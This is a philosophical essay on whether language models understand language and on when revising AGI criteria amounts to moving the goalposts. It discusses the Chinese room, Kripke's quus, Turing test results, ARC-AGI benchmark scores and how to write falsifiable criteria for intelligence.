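According to the *systems reply*, the room doesn't support the third premise as Searle intends, because he is only one part of the system. He is like a single component inside a computer, and nobody expects the component to know Chinese. If anything understands the questions, it is the whole system, which includes the man, the rules and the symbols.

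Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He found it absurd to say that a man doesn't understand Chinese but that the man together with some bits of paper does.

Searle's answer assumes that he must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which doesn't follow. A computer can simulate an older machine, and the simulated machine may be able to open a file that the computer's own software can't read. Likewise, a second set of beliefs might exist in Searle's head, run by his efforts but not available to him. If you asked him in English whether he knew Chinese, he would say no, but the answer to the same question in Chinese might be yes.

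This shows only that Searle's lack of understanding doesn't prove that nothing understands. The system may not understand either. Intuitions about a man with a rule book are also a poor guide because of the scale of the work. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each word needs about two trillion simple arithmetic operations per word. At one operation a second, Searle would take more than 60,000 years to write the first word of his reply.

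Sahlgren and Carlsson offer a bolder version of the systems reply. They argue that if "real" understanding makes no difference to behaviour, it need not concern us. This is reasonable for someone who only wants customer complaints sent to the right department. But Block's look-up table would also behave well for an hour, and people want to know about understanding partly to predict how a system will behave in untested cases. Whether a system deserves moral consideration could also depend precisely on what happens inside it.

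Searle later held that a state can have content of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious. Nobody knows whether language models meet this condition, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) denies that understanding language requires consciousness. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough even if models had it. Searle's Chinese room example supports Krzanowski's claim, since the man in the room is conscious but doesn't know Chinese.

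Testing this condition on people settles less than testing the others did, because every ordinary speaker is conscious, so we have no example of someone who plainly means something without being conscious. The feeling of understanding, however, is unreliable in people. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Most lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices worked. If conscious understanding means an inner sense of having grasped something, people can have that sense without having grasped it.

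### Full cognition from ordinary observations

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start with what they think anyone can observe. When you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands your question and answers it. They think it is a mistake to begin with a list of conditions. They then argue that mental states depend on one another. Something that answers questions must understand them, which requires beliefs, and something that acts on beliefs has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. In a section heading, they tell readers to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese room thought experiments.

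Cappelen and Dever are good at exposing weak arguments on the other side. They answer the common criticism that a language model is "just" autocomplete by pointing out that something can be one thing and also more than that. Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just that, and a hundred-dollar bill is linen and cotton but also worth a hundred dollars. They also deny that odd mistakes show that a system lacks a mind, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that such mistakes show a lack of general intelligence.

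The first step, "It answered my question," is the weak one. It may be a plain observation, but we also say that a pocket calculator gave us the answer, and nobody concludes that the calculator has goals. Beliefs and goals don't follow from answering in the thin sense that fits a calculator, and a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed ChatGPT answering in the full sense. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has goals can also use the links between mental states in reverse, to conclude that it doesn't really answer questions.

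Cappelen and Dever contrast ChatGPT with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions. They say the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model might only be better at producing the same illusion. The second point is more serious because it would still apply if models stopped making mistakes. An impression that lasts through a long conversation is still better evidence than one that disappears after five minutes, but it isn't strong enough to establish beliefs, desires and goals all at once.

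### Plus and quus

A sceptic might ask for a fact about the model that settles what it means by a word, which is a more exact standard than any of the five conditions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that such a fact is hard to find even for a person.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit, and Kripke chose a small one for convenience.) Now someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which works like this:

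- If both numbers are less than 57, *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum of *x* and *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums fit both plus and quus. For example, you once said that 20 + 30 is 50, and 20 quus 30 is also 50. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

Appealing to a method you learned, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't answer the sceptic, who can ask what you meant by "count", since you have only ever counted small heaps. You were disposed to answer 125, but that doesn't settle what you meant either, because dispositions include mistakes. Suppose Ed always forgets to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, he adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, adds 6 and 5 to get 11, and answers 115. We want to say that Ed means plus and is bad at adding. If his dispositions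 determined what he meant, 115 would be the right answer to the question as he understood it.

Anyone who says that a model means nothing because no fact about it fixes one meaning has to consider whether such a fact exists for people. If it doesn't, the lack of one doesn't distinguish models from us. If it does, the critic should say what the fact is, so that someone can check whether models have it. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about reference. A model learns from so many communities that it may often be unclear which of several things its word refers to, but this is also true of people, to a lesser degree.

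One reply is that a person belongs to a community that corrects her. A teacher will correct a child who answers 5, and Kripke thought that our practice of saying what someone means depends on this sort of agreement with others. The community gives meaning to the difference between being right and merely thinking you are right, which Ed could not do alone.

Models are subject to a weaker form of this correction. Training corrects them on an enormous scale, and users can correct them in conversation, but in most systems a conversation doesn't change the model permanently. Models also tend to give way to users who are wrong. A pupil who accepted either 125 or 5 as the answer to 68 + 57, depending on who spoke last, would not seem to have grasped addition. Members of a community also correct other people and have to answer for their own mistakes. Models already correct people, but it is mostly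 their makers who answer for the models' mistakes.

Appealing to the community doesn't solve the whole puzzle, because its members have also done only finitely many sums, and the sceptic can ask whether all of them meant quus. David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural function than quus, and that a word stands for the more natural candidate unless something prevents it. If that is the answer, it could apply to a machine as much as to a person.

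### The singleton fallacy

Sahlgren and Carlsson think there may be no single right condition for understanding. They use the term *singleton fallacy* for treating "understanding" as the name of one uniform thing, which language models either have or lack. They distinguish at least four kinds. Structural understanding lets someone use an expression properly in sentences, and referential understanding lets them pick out the thing it stands for. Social understanding lets them tell what another person wants, and performative understanding lets them carry out the action that someone mentions.

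Someone can have one kind of understanding without another. If a man with his arms full calls "Door!" and you reply "Yes, it is", you have shown structural and referential understanding but not social understanding. Most people understand "do a backflip and land in a split" well enough to recognise the move, but couldn't do it. Sahlgren and Carlsson say that a model trained only on text has structural understanding, and they see no theoretical reason to exclude this from "real" understanding.

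They are right that the word covers several abilities. Their distinction goes further than the context-sensitivity of "understands", since it concerns different kinds of understanding and not only different amounts. It also describes the human cases better. Putnam, for example, had a structural grasp of "beech" but could not have picked out a beech in a wood.

The charge of fallacy is less convincing. Bender and Koller gave an explicit definition of understanding and argued that models don't satisfy it. This doesn't commit them to denying that other kinds exist, and their definition may be too narrow without their argument being fallacious. Searle could also accept all four kinds and still say that the room has none of them. Nor does including something in a list of kinds of understanding show that it is one. A decoy duck, for example, is not a kind of duck. To show that structural understanding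 is a kind of understanding, Sahlgren and Carlsson need an argument about what it does for those who have it.

More recent writers have often drawn such distinctions themselves. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) separates inferential from referential semantics, internal from external causes of reference, and plain language models from chatbots trained on feedback. He counts 16 possible combinations and finds that people have defended only five. He defends a sixth, in which plain language models and chatbots both have inferential and referential semantics.

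Distinguishing several kinds of understanding makes the opposite mistake possible. A company might establish that its model has structural understanding and then advertise that the model understands its customers, which most people will take to include knowing what they want. A hospital that plans to use a model should ask about each kind separately. When a nurse says "She's allergic to penicillin", the model may infer that the patient shouldn't have amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, but miss that the nurse is saying this because the model has just prescribed amoxicillin.

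## When changing the standard is justified

When a model shows one kind of understanding and a critic then asks for another, defenders of AI call this moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives two examples. People treated chess as a sign of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered less. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 with little news coverage. A friend of the article's author says that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. They may well have, but they would have been judging it before they had time to find its weaknesses.

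### What counts as moving the goalposts

A person moves the goalposts when she accepts a condition as enough to show that a system has, say, understanding, and then, after a system meets it, replaces it with a harder one only to keep denying that the system understands.

Saying that a machine must pass a test to count as intelligent is different from saying that passing would be enough. Suppose Nina says in 1990 that no machine can be intelligent unless it plays good chess. A machine does so in 1997, and she still says that it isn't intelligent. Nina hasn't changed her standard, because she never said that good chess would be enough.

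The complaint also has to be about one person, because public debate can shift without anyone changing their standard. If Nina thought chess was enough and Omar had always wanted a machine that could hold a conversation, debate might turn from chess to conversation after 1997 because Nina was satisfied and Omar wasn't. To newspaper readers, it would look as though "we" had changed the definition.

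People call the wider pattern the "AI effect". Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual remark was about *intelligence*, which is a different claim. People may stop calling route-finding "AI" simply because they now call it a map app, without thinking any less of the program. But if they say that route-finding never needed intelligence, they are downgrading what the program achieved.

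### Four good reasons for a change

A system may turn out to meet a condition without having the property that the condition was supposed to indicate. To show this, a critic needs evidence about the system beyond the fact that it is a machine.

A test may also be contaminated because the system saw the questions, or close copies of them, during training. The critic should then set new questions on the same subject with the same pass mark, as the chemistry teacher did with Dev. This replaces the contaminated evidence without changing the condition.

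Sometimes an AI's success reveals a condition that people already held but had never stated. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from spring 2026, describes a graduate class on AI companions. One student had friends they knew only through online messages. Thinking about chatbots made the student notice an expectation that online friends would meet if one travelled near the other. If a friend came to a meeting a short drive away and never got in touch, the student would rightly feel hurt. A chatbot can't satisfy this condition because it can't visit anyone. The example is convincing because the hurt shows that people already applied the condition to each other. A condition that nobody had ever applied to people would be more suspicious.

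Finally, the purpose may change. A hotel might test a translation program on menus and later want to use it when a guest is ill. The new use requires a harder test, but the hotel has no reason to say that the program failed the old one.

Anyone can claim one of these reasons, so the claim needs checking case by case.

### Chess

After Greenblatt's chess program beat Dreyfus, Papert argued that Dreyfus was in trouble whether or not he called it a significant development, partly because he had never said what would count as significant. Dreyfus had also claimed that AI research had stagnated, and Papert complained that he didn't say how to measure progress or how much of it would prove him wrong. When Dreyfus protested that his remark about amateur chess described only the programs of the time, Papert asked whether he would have made it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.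 Papert also asked whether Dreyfus would use the same defence for his claim that digital computers *cannot* behave intelligently if one did so tomorrow. That defence would fail because the claim covers future machines too.

Dreyfus was at fault for attacking a whole field without setting a standard that its researchers could meet. He did not, strictly speaking, move the goalposts, because he never said that amateur chess would be enough for intelligence.

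Some researchers did treat chess as a test of intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this guess in 1997 when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it couldn't play checkers. It chose its moves by examining about 200 million positions a second.

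Facts about Deep Blue showed that chess was a poor proxy for intelligence, and people could accept those facts whatever they thought about machines in general. Scientific American cites Hofstadter's view that we redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines cross them. Hofstadter himself had good reason to redraw the border after machines mastered chess.

The same argument applies to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could only play Go. The argument doesn't apply to a language model that passes a bar exam, because the same model can also write software and explain photosynthesis. Someone who dismisses the exam result needs another reason, such as evidence that the questions were in the model's training data.

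### The Turing test

Many people treated the Turing test as enough. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version, in which an interrogator messages a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. This is harder for the machine than a test with one partner, because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person.

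The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and the two studies together produced 1,023 games. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received a "persona", which told them to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

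The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

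The interrogators weren't just guessing, because then every system would have scored about 50%, and ELIZA scored lower. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the real people in both groups.

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama pass when given the persona, but that the test measures how humanlike a system is and doesn't measure intelligence directly. Their results support this. The same GPT-4.5 model scored twice as high when it was prompted to give short answers and not to know too much, and a test is a poor proxy for intelligence if a system can improve its score by hiding what it knows. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, and some judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

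Playing a character well takes skill, and the machine has to seem more human than an actual person, which is harder than sounding plausible. The result is therefore evidence of some real ability, but it is not enough to establish general intelligence.

According to Gilestro, critics clearly moved the goalposts by discarding the Turing test once a machine had passed it. This criticism applies to anyone who accepted the test until 2025 and then dropped it without giving a reason. But John Searle and Ned Block had rejected the test decades earlier, Searle with his Chinese room argument in 1980 and Block with his look-up table in 1981.

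In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate. A critic who insists on a two-hour test today is therefore applying a standard set in 2002. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that mark even without the persona. Across both groups, interrogators identified the human in 64% of its games.

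Jones and Bergen suggest that people now look for social rather than intellectual signs of humanity because computers have become so good at logic and arithmetic. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found a similar pattern in experiments published in 2023 as *The AI Effect*. People who had just read about advances in AI rated traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality or a sense of morality, as more essential to being human than other participants did.

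This is good evidence that news about machines can change what people say about human nature. It is weaker evidence of goalpost moving, because "essential to being human" does not mean "required for intelligence". Some participants may also have taken "essential" to mean "distinctive". If so, learning that machines can do something is a good reason to look elsewhere for what makes humans different. But if people do the same with the word "intelligent", they will keep raising the standard without noticing.

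### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC's makers have released two successors as AI systems improved, which looks like an obvious example of moving the goalposts.

*Summits and Goalposts* puts the best early score on the first version of ARC-AGI at about 5%. That seems low, because the winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles. Scores on the third version started much lower. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people had solved all 135 of its games, but no leading model reached 1%. The July scores in the table below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

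| Version | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019), grid puzzles | About 5% to 20% | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025), harder grid puzzles | Single digits | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 91.25% (contest winner, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), games without instructions | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026); 100% in the more generous set-up (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

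Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not percentages of games solved. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model solved fewer than one game in ten. But a model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would also score about 7.8%.

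The choice of baseline therefore greatly affects the score. The Decoder's launch report describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September ARC Prize compared Astra's action counts with those of the median player who finished each level. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 15 and the model 20. The same play by the model then scores 25% against the second-best player and 56% against the median one.

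The test conditions were also disputed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in an official set-up that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that models do best when they can remember what they have done. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material when the conversation gets long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new score at 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title claims only a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

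Chollet replied that testers may not use software built for the benchmark but may use general settings available to every customer. This rule has a good justification, regardless of which company benefits. Using software that researchers had written for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the skill must have come from the people who wrote the software. General settings don't contain anyone's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of set-up, a change that favours the machines.

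Astra's 99.9% also comes from a set-up that kept its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still an enormous rise, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% holds the two models to different standards.

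There were good reasons to replace the grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only seven million parameters and no pretraining scored competitively. Nobody would call such a small network generally intelligent, so a good score on the puzzles can't be enough to show general intelligence. Many of the other gains in 2025 came from systems that wrote a program for each puzzle and used feedback to improve it repeatedly. This method is useful, but it works best when a puzzle provides clear feedback.

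There is also some evidence that training on similar games has affected ARC-AGI-3 scores. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the ARC-AGI-3 games became public. The model's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when one Witness game combined rules in an unusual way. These results are consistent with training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, though they don't establish what data Anthropic used.

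When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not called such a score sufficient and then changed its standard. But because it put "AGI" in the test's name, it should expect people to treat a perfect score as proof.

### Lakatos's test

*Summits and Goalposts* proposes a general way to tell a justified revision from an excuse, based on a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When observations contradict a theory, its supporters can nearly always save it by adding an assumption. The research programme is *progressive* if the addition leads to new, testable predictions, and *degenerating* if it only accounts for the observations that contradicted the theory.

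The essay's progressive example is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it must be. Johann Galle found it there in 1846. The essay's degenerating example is Earth-centred astronomy, in which astronomers kept adding small circles, called epicycles, to the paths of the planets. The epicycles fitted the old observations but did not predict anything new.

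By this test, a critic who says "that wasn't real reasoning" each time a machine succeeds is making ad hoc changes to protect a theory. According to the essay, Chollet and his colleagues do better because, with each version of ARC, they name the abilities they expect machines to lack and provide a way to check. For ARC-AGI-3, those abilities were exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning.

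The essay also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. Astra beat both scores within months. This doesn't weaken the proposal, which is about how people revise a test, not how long the test lasts. The essay had already called the new summit "probably false".

A more serious objection is that the designers choose tasks because machines fail them, so a low first score is guaranteed and can't count as a successful prediction. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the puzzles that people find easy. If the designers keep only the puzzles it fails, it will score zero on the new test. A second model that also solves 90% of easy puzzles, but whose failures are unrelated to those of the first, will score about 90%. The scores would differ by about 90 percentage points even though the models are equally good. Real models probably share many weaknesses, so the effect is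 smaller in practice, but it still exaggerates both the first failure and the later progress.

A new test counts as progressive only if its designers can use it to predict something they didn't build into it. They might predict that models they didn't use in designing the test will fail, or that the same weakness will appear in tasks that look quite different. Chollet also proposed a stopping rule in 2024, writing that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this rule, the difficulty of finding such tasks is part of the evidence, but outsiders can't assess that difficulty unless the designers say how many ideas they tried and discarded.

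ARC Prize did make one prediction of the kind Lakatos wanted. It expected AIs to need many more actions than a person, even in games they solved. Astra used about half as many as the human baseline, and ARC Prize reported plainly that the prediction had failed. It deserves credit for taking the risk, but Lakatos also required some of a programme's bold predictions to succeed. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. That proposal was just as testable, but Vulcan did not exist. ARC Prize's prediction seems closer to the one about Vulcan, since it was testable but wrong.

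Lakatos's test also doesn't suit every kind of change. Claims that a test is a poor proxy or was contaminated have checkable consequences. But a hotel that starts to care about medical emergencies isn't predicting anything. Its new standard is justified if it suits the new purpose.

### Lowering the standard

Critics of the industry make the opposite complaint. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus argues that people keep weakening the definition of AGI so that they can announce it sooner. This moves the goalposts in the other direction, to reach a new verdict rather than protect an old one.

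He describes four ways of doing it. One is to define AGI by economically valuable work, which leaves out flexibility. He says a company could replace every job with a separate narrow program and still not have a general system. Another is to define AGI by profit. A third is to make the definition fit whatever current systems can do, which he accuses a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of doing. The last is to write at length about AGI without defining it.

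OpenAI's charter has defined AGI by economic value since 2018, so that definition can't be a retreat from "generally smarter than humans", which the company gave as its definition five years later. Marcus contrasts the two and says there has been mission creep since the later one, from February 2023. The profit condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is a better example of mission creep, though OpenAI seems to have added it to the charter's test rather than replacing the test.

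Marcus objects that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig changed the definition of general intelligence, and also that the systems of 2023 didn't do what the pair claimed, since those systems invented facts in biographies and made illegal chess moves. But if the systems failed to meet the new definition, it wasn't loose enough to include them, and Marcus has shown at most that it was less demanding than his own.

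Gary Marcus says that his own goalposts have not moved, and this is fairly easy to check because he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed specific tasks for AI. These include following the plot and characters of a film, cooking in any kitchen, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. AI has since come much closer to doing the last of these. When a system can do everything on the list, people will be able to see whether he keeps to his standard.

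Some people who seem to have redefined a term may have disagreed about its meaning from the start. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes an essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, who thinks "AGI" was a more useful term when AGI was further away. Around 2006, it meant something far more capable than a spam filter, and nobody needed to be more precise. She says today's best systems are inside the "fuzzy conceptual cloud", meeting some people's definitions but falling well short of others'.

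People can hold different standards for AGI for years without noticing, because they will agree that AI isn't there yet as long as it falls far short of every standard. In 2006, someone who had always pictured a typical person and someone who had always pictured a Nobel laureate could both say "we're nowhere near AGI." Each may now suspect the other of moving the goalposts, though neither has changed standards. Toner's point explains how an honest disagreement could stay hidden for so long, but it doesn't excuse a speaker who wrote down one definition and now uses another.

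### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks no performance by a machine could count against much of the scepticism about AI, which he considers a worse fault than shifting conditions. Sceptics define real intelligence so that a machine can't qualify, then dismiss whatever it does as imitation. He calls this the mimicry trap. His criticism covers scepticism about machine intelligence, not consciousness.

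Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had written the poems, which nobody would have asked of a white poet, and Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work. Gilestro says he is comparing the reasoning and not the moral stakes. The comparison is still imperfect, because a sceptic in the mimicry trap admits that the performance is good but denies that it means anything. Gilestro says Jefferson did not call the poems technically deficient, but Jefferson did attack their quality when he described them as "below the dignity of criticism".

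Gilestro's seven questions for detecting the trap include what evidence would change the critic's mind, whether she would apply the same standard to people, and whether she has dropped a test after a machine passed it "without providing principled reasons for the change". That qualification allows her to drop a test for any of the four good reasons.

Gilestro is too quick to call the contamination objection "unfalsifiable by design". Ning's private games are one way to test it. Gilestro describes another, in which researchers ran an AI system on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and searched its reasoning for signs that it had retrieved published solutions. The objection is unfalsifiable only when a critic refuses to accept the results of such checks and answers every clean one with "it must have been in there somewhere".

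The best reply to Gilestro is that a system trained on human writing can show the signs of a trait without having the trait. Yellow and black stripes are a reliable sign of a sting in wasps, but hoverflies, which have no sting, evolved similar stripes because they benefited from looking like wasps. Similarly, "I see what you mean" is decent evidence of understanding when a person says it, but a model trained on millions of human conversations would learn to produce the same words whether or not it understood anything. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober have made a similar argument against inferring consciousness from humanlike behaviour in machines.

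This reply doesn't depend on a prejudice against machines, since it would apply equally to a person who had memorised the right phrases. It is also testable, because a model that has only learned the signs should do badly where the training text provides nothing to copy.

But the reply is weaker against claims about intelligence, which are the ones Gilestro makes. A wasp's stripes are separate from its sting, whereas a system that solves a new problem has used the ability in question. We can still ask how widely the ability extends, and Gilestro agrees that testers should find out. He overstates his case when he adds that nobody asks people to succeed for the right reasons, since mathematics teachers do this whenever they tell pupils to show their working.

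He also argues that requiring consciousness or a biological brain for intelligence is unscientific, because no evidence could refute the requirement. But the same is true of his own definition of intelligence as flexible, goal-directed behaviour in new situations. No experiment could show that the word means something else. A sceptic who says that by "understanding" she means conscious understanding, and that she knows of no test for it in machines, has not changed her standard. But without a test, she isn't entitled to say that machines fail it.

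## How to write a criterion that keeps its meaning

If someone writes down what a system must do to count as intelligent, other people can check later whether she has changed her standard. They can't check much if she wrote only that it must perform "at a human level", because she can still choose the humans, the tasks and the marking after seeing the results. The following sentence leaves her less room:

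> System S, with stated tools and budget, does tasks D at least as well as group R under matched conditions, as scored by rule A and judged by J.

S is one version of a system with particular settings, since a company may change both and keep the name. Tools include software, internet access and human help, the last of which is easy to forget. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If a mathematician and an AI model solved one of these problems together, someone who had forecast that "AI" would solve one could claim to have been right, but a sceptic could answer that a mathematician had helped.

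The budget covers time and money. D includes both the tasks and how they are chosen. Conditions match if the people and the system get the same instructions, practice and materials, as far as possible. A covers how to mark each task and how to combine the marks, since different ways of combining them can reverse a verdict. J is whoever applies the rule, and readers should know what J stands to gain.

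*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) specifies most of these parts. It uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and experienced workers made over 60,000 judgments of the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study covers only tasks that a language model can at least attempt, so the 70% is not a share of all work.

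A sentence that reports a result describes what a system does. To conclude that the system is AGI, a speaker also needs the premise that anything that does this is AGI. If the speaker states the two separately, a listener can accept the result and still reject the label.

### Five checks

A criterion can have all its parts and still be a bad one. Five questions will find most of the faults:

1. Does the reference group itself pass?
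2. Does a calculator pass?
3. Would a look-up table pass, and does that matter for this property?
4. Does the consequence drawn follow from this threshold?
5. Has the speaker said beforehand what a pass would change?

People fail tests meant to describe human ability more often than one might expect. The forecasting site Metaculus (2023) defines a "weakly general" AI by four tasks, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". One is to reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Three-quarters of test-takers score below that. Graduates would presumably do better, but many would not find it easy. Another task is to explore every room in the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A graduate who could do one of the four tasks might still not manage all of them, so whoever wrote the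 definition should have tried the whole set on some graduates.

The calculator stands for any system that plainly lacks the property. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a "Modern Turing Test". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes it as the ability to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. A program whose only instruction is to bet everything on a row of three numbers at roulette could pass. On a wheel with 37 numbers, it has a 3 in 37 chance of ending up with $1.2 million, so about 81 in a thousand copies would succeed with one bet each. Requiring success in nine attempts out of ten would exclude this program, but it would also exclude nearly all human investors.

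An airline that wants a program to give the baggage allowance for each fare can accept one that reads it from a table. A table of answers would also get full marks on a published exam, but that wouldn't support a claim of general intelligence. Freire and colleagues recall that Descartes thought the sign of reason was the ability to reply suitably in indefinitely varied circumstances. J can get closer to testing that by writing the questions after the developers have finished the system. Block's imaginary table would still pass, so a criterion that rules it out needs a condition on how the system produces its answers.

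The fourth question is what people infer from a pass. If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". That would not show that the models could do most office jobs alone. If a job consists of ten tasks in a row and a model has an independent 95% chance of doing each one acceptably, it will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. A client may also want better than minimally sufficient work.

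Stating beforehand what will follow from a result matters because results are easy to reinterpret. Suppose a law firm tests a model against its trainees and the model wins. If the partners said before the test that they would let a winning model write first drafts, they have to do so or explain why not. If they said nothing, the supplier can claim that the model is ready to replace lawyers, the partners can claim that the test was only a game, and nobody can show that either has changed position.

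### "Astra is AGI"

Shane Legg's comparison with a typical person can be turned into a criterion like this:

> GPT-6 Astra, as released, takes a test of 500 unpublished cognitive tasks of ten kinds. Its average mark is at least the median adult's, and it scores in the bottom tenth of adults on no more than one kind of task. It has a computer and internet access but no human help, and running it costs no more than a person's time. The adults get the same instructions and tools. An institute with no financial interest in OpenAI runs the test and marks the answers without knowing who wrote them.

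The condition about the bottom tenth is included because Astra's abilities are uneven. By definition, one adult in ten is in the bottom tenth for each kind of task, so over ten kinds adults have one such weakness on average. A rule that allowed none would be stricter than most people realise. Half of all adults would still fail on the average mark, and nobody thinks that they lack general intelligence. Failing half of all adults is acceptable if the claim is that Astra matches a typical adult. If the claim is only that Astra has general intelligence, the required average should be much lower, perhaps a mark that nine adults in ten reach.

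A calculator would fail this test, and so would a table of old exam answers. Nobody has published a result for Astra on a test like this one. Astra's launch scores on office work can't replace such a result, because they don't show how ordinary adults would have done on the same tasks.

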